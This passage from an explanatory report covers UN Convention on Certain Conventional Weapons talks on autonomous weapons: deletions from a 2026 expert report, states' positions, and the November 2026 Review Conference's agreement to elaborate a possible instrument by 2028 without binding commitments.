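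The law of attack still applies to every weapon that the deleted passages covered, so the deletions did not make any of these uses lawful, but states lost an agreed list of what obeying the law involves in practice. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the result was well below its expectations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia also welcomed the report, but repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Both could support the report because it did not decide whether any new law would follow.

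### The Review Conference of November 2026

That decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties begin negotiating rules. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 states, by the campaign's own count.

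This was not enough under the consensus rule. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and activists also blamed the United States.

Supporters and critics interpreted the outcome differently. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. This goes a little further than the previous mandate, under which the experts only formulated elements. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the agreement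 left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

In 2028 a single government will again be able to block the others. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as many did for cluster munitions in 2008. There they could restore the deleted safeguards and add a ban on weapons that target people. But the United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.
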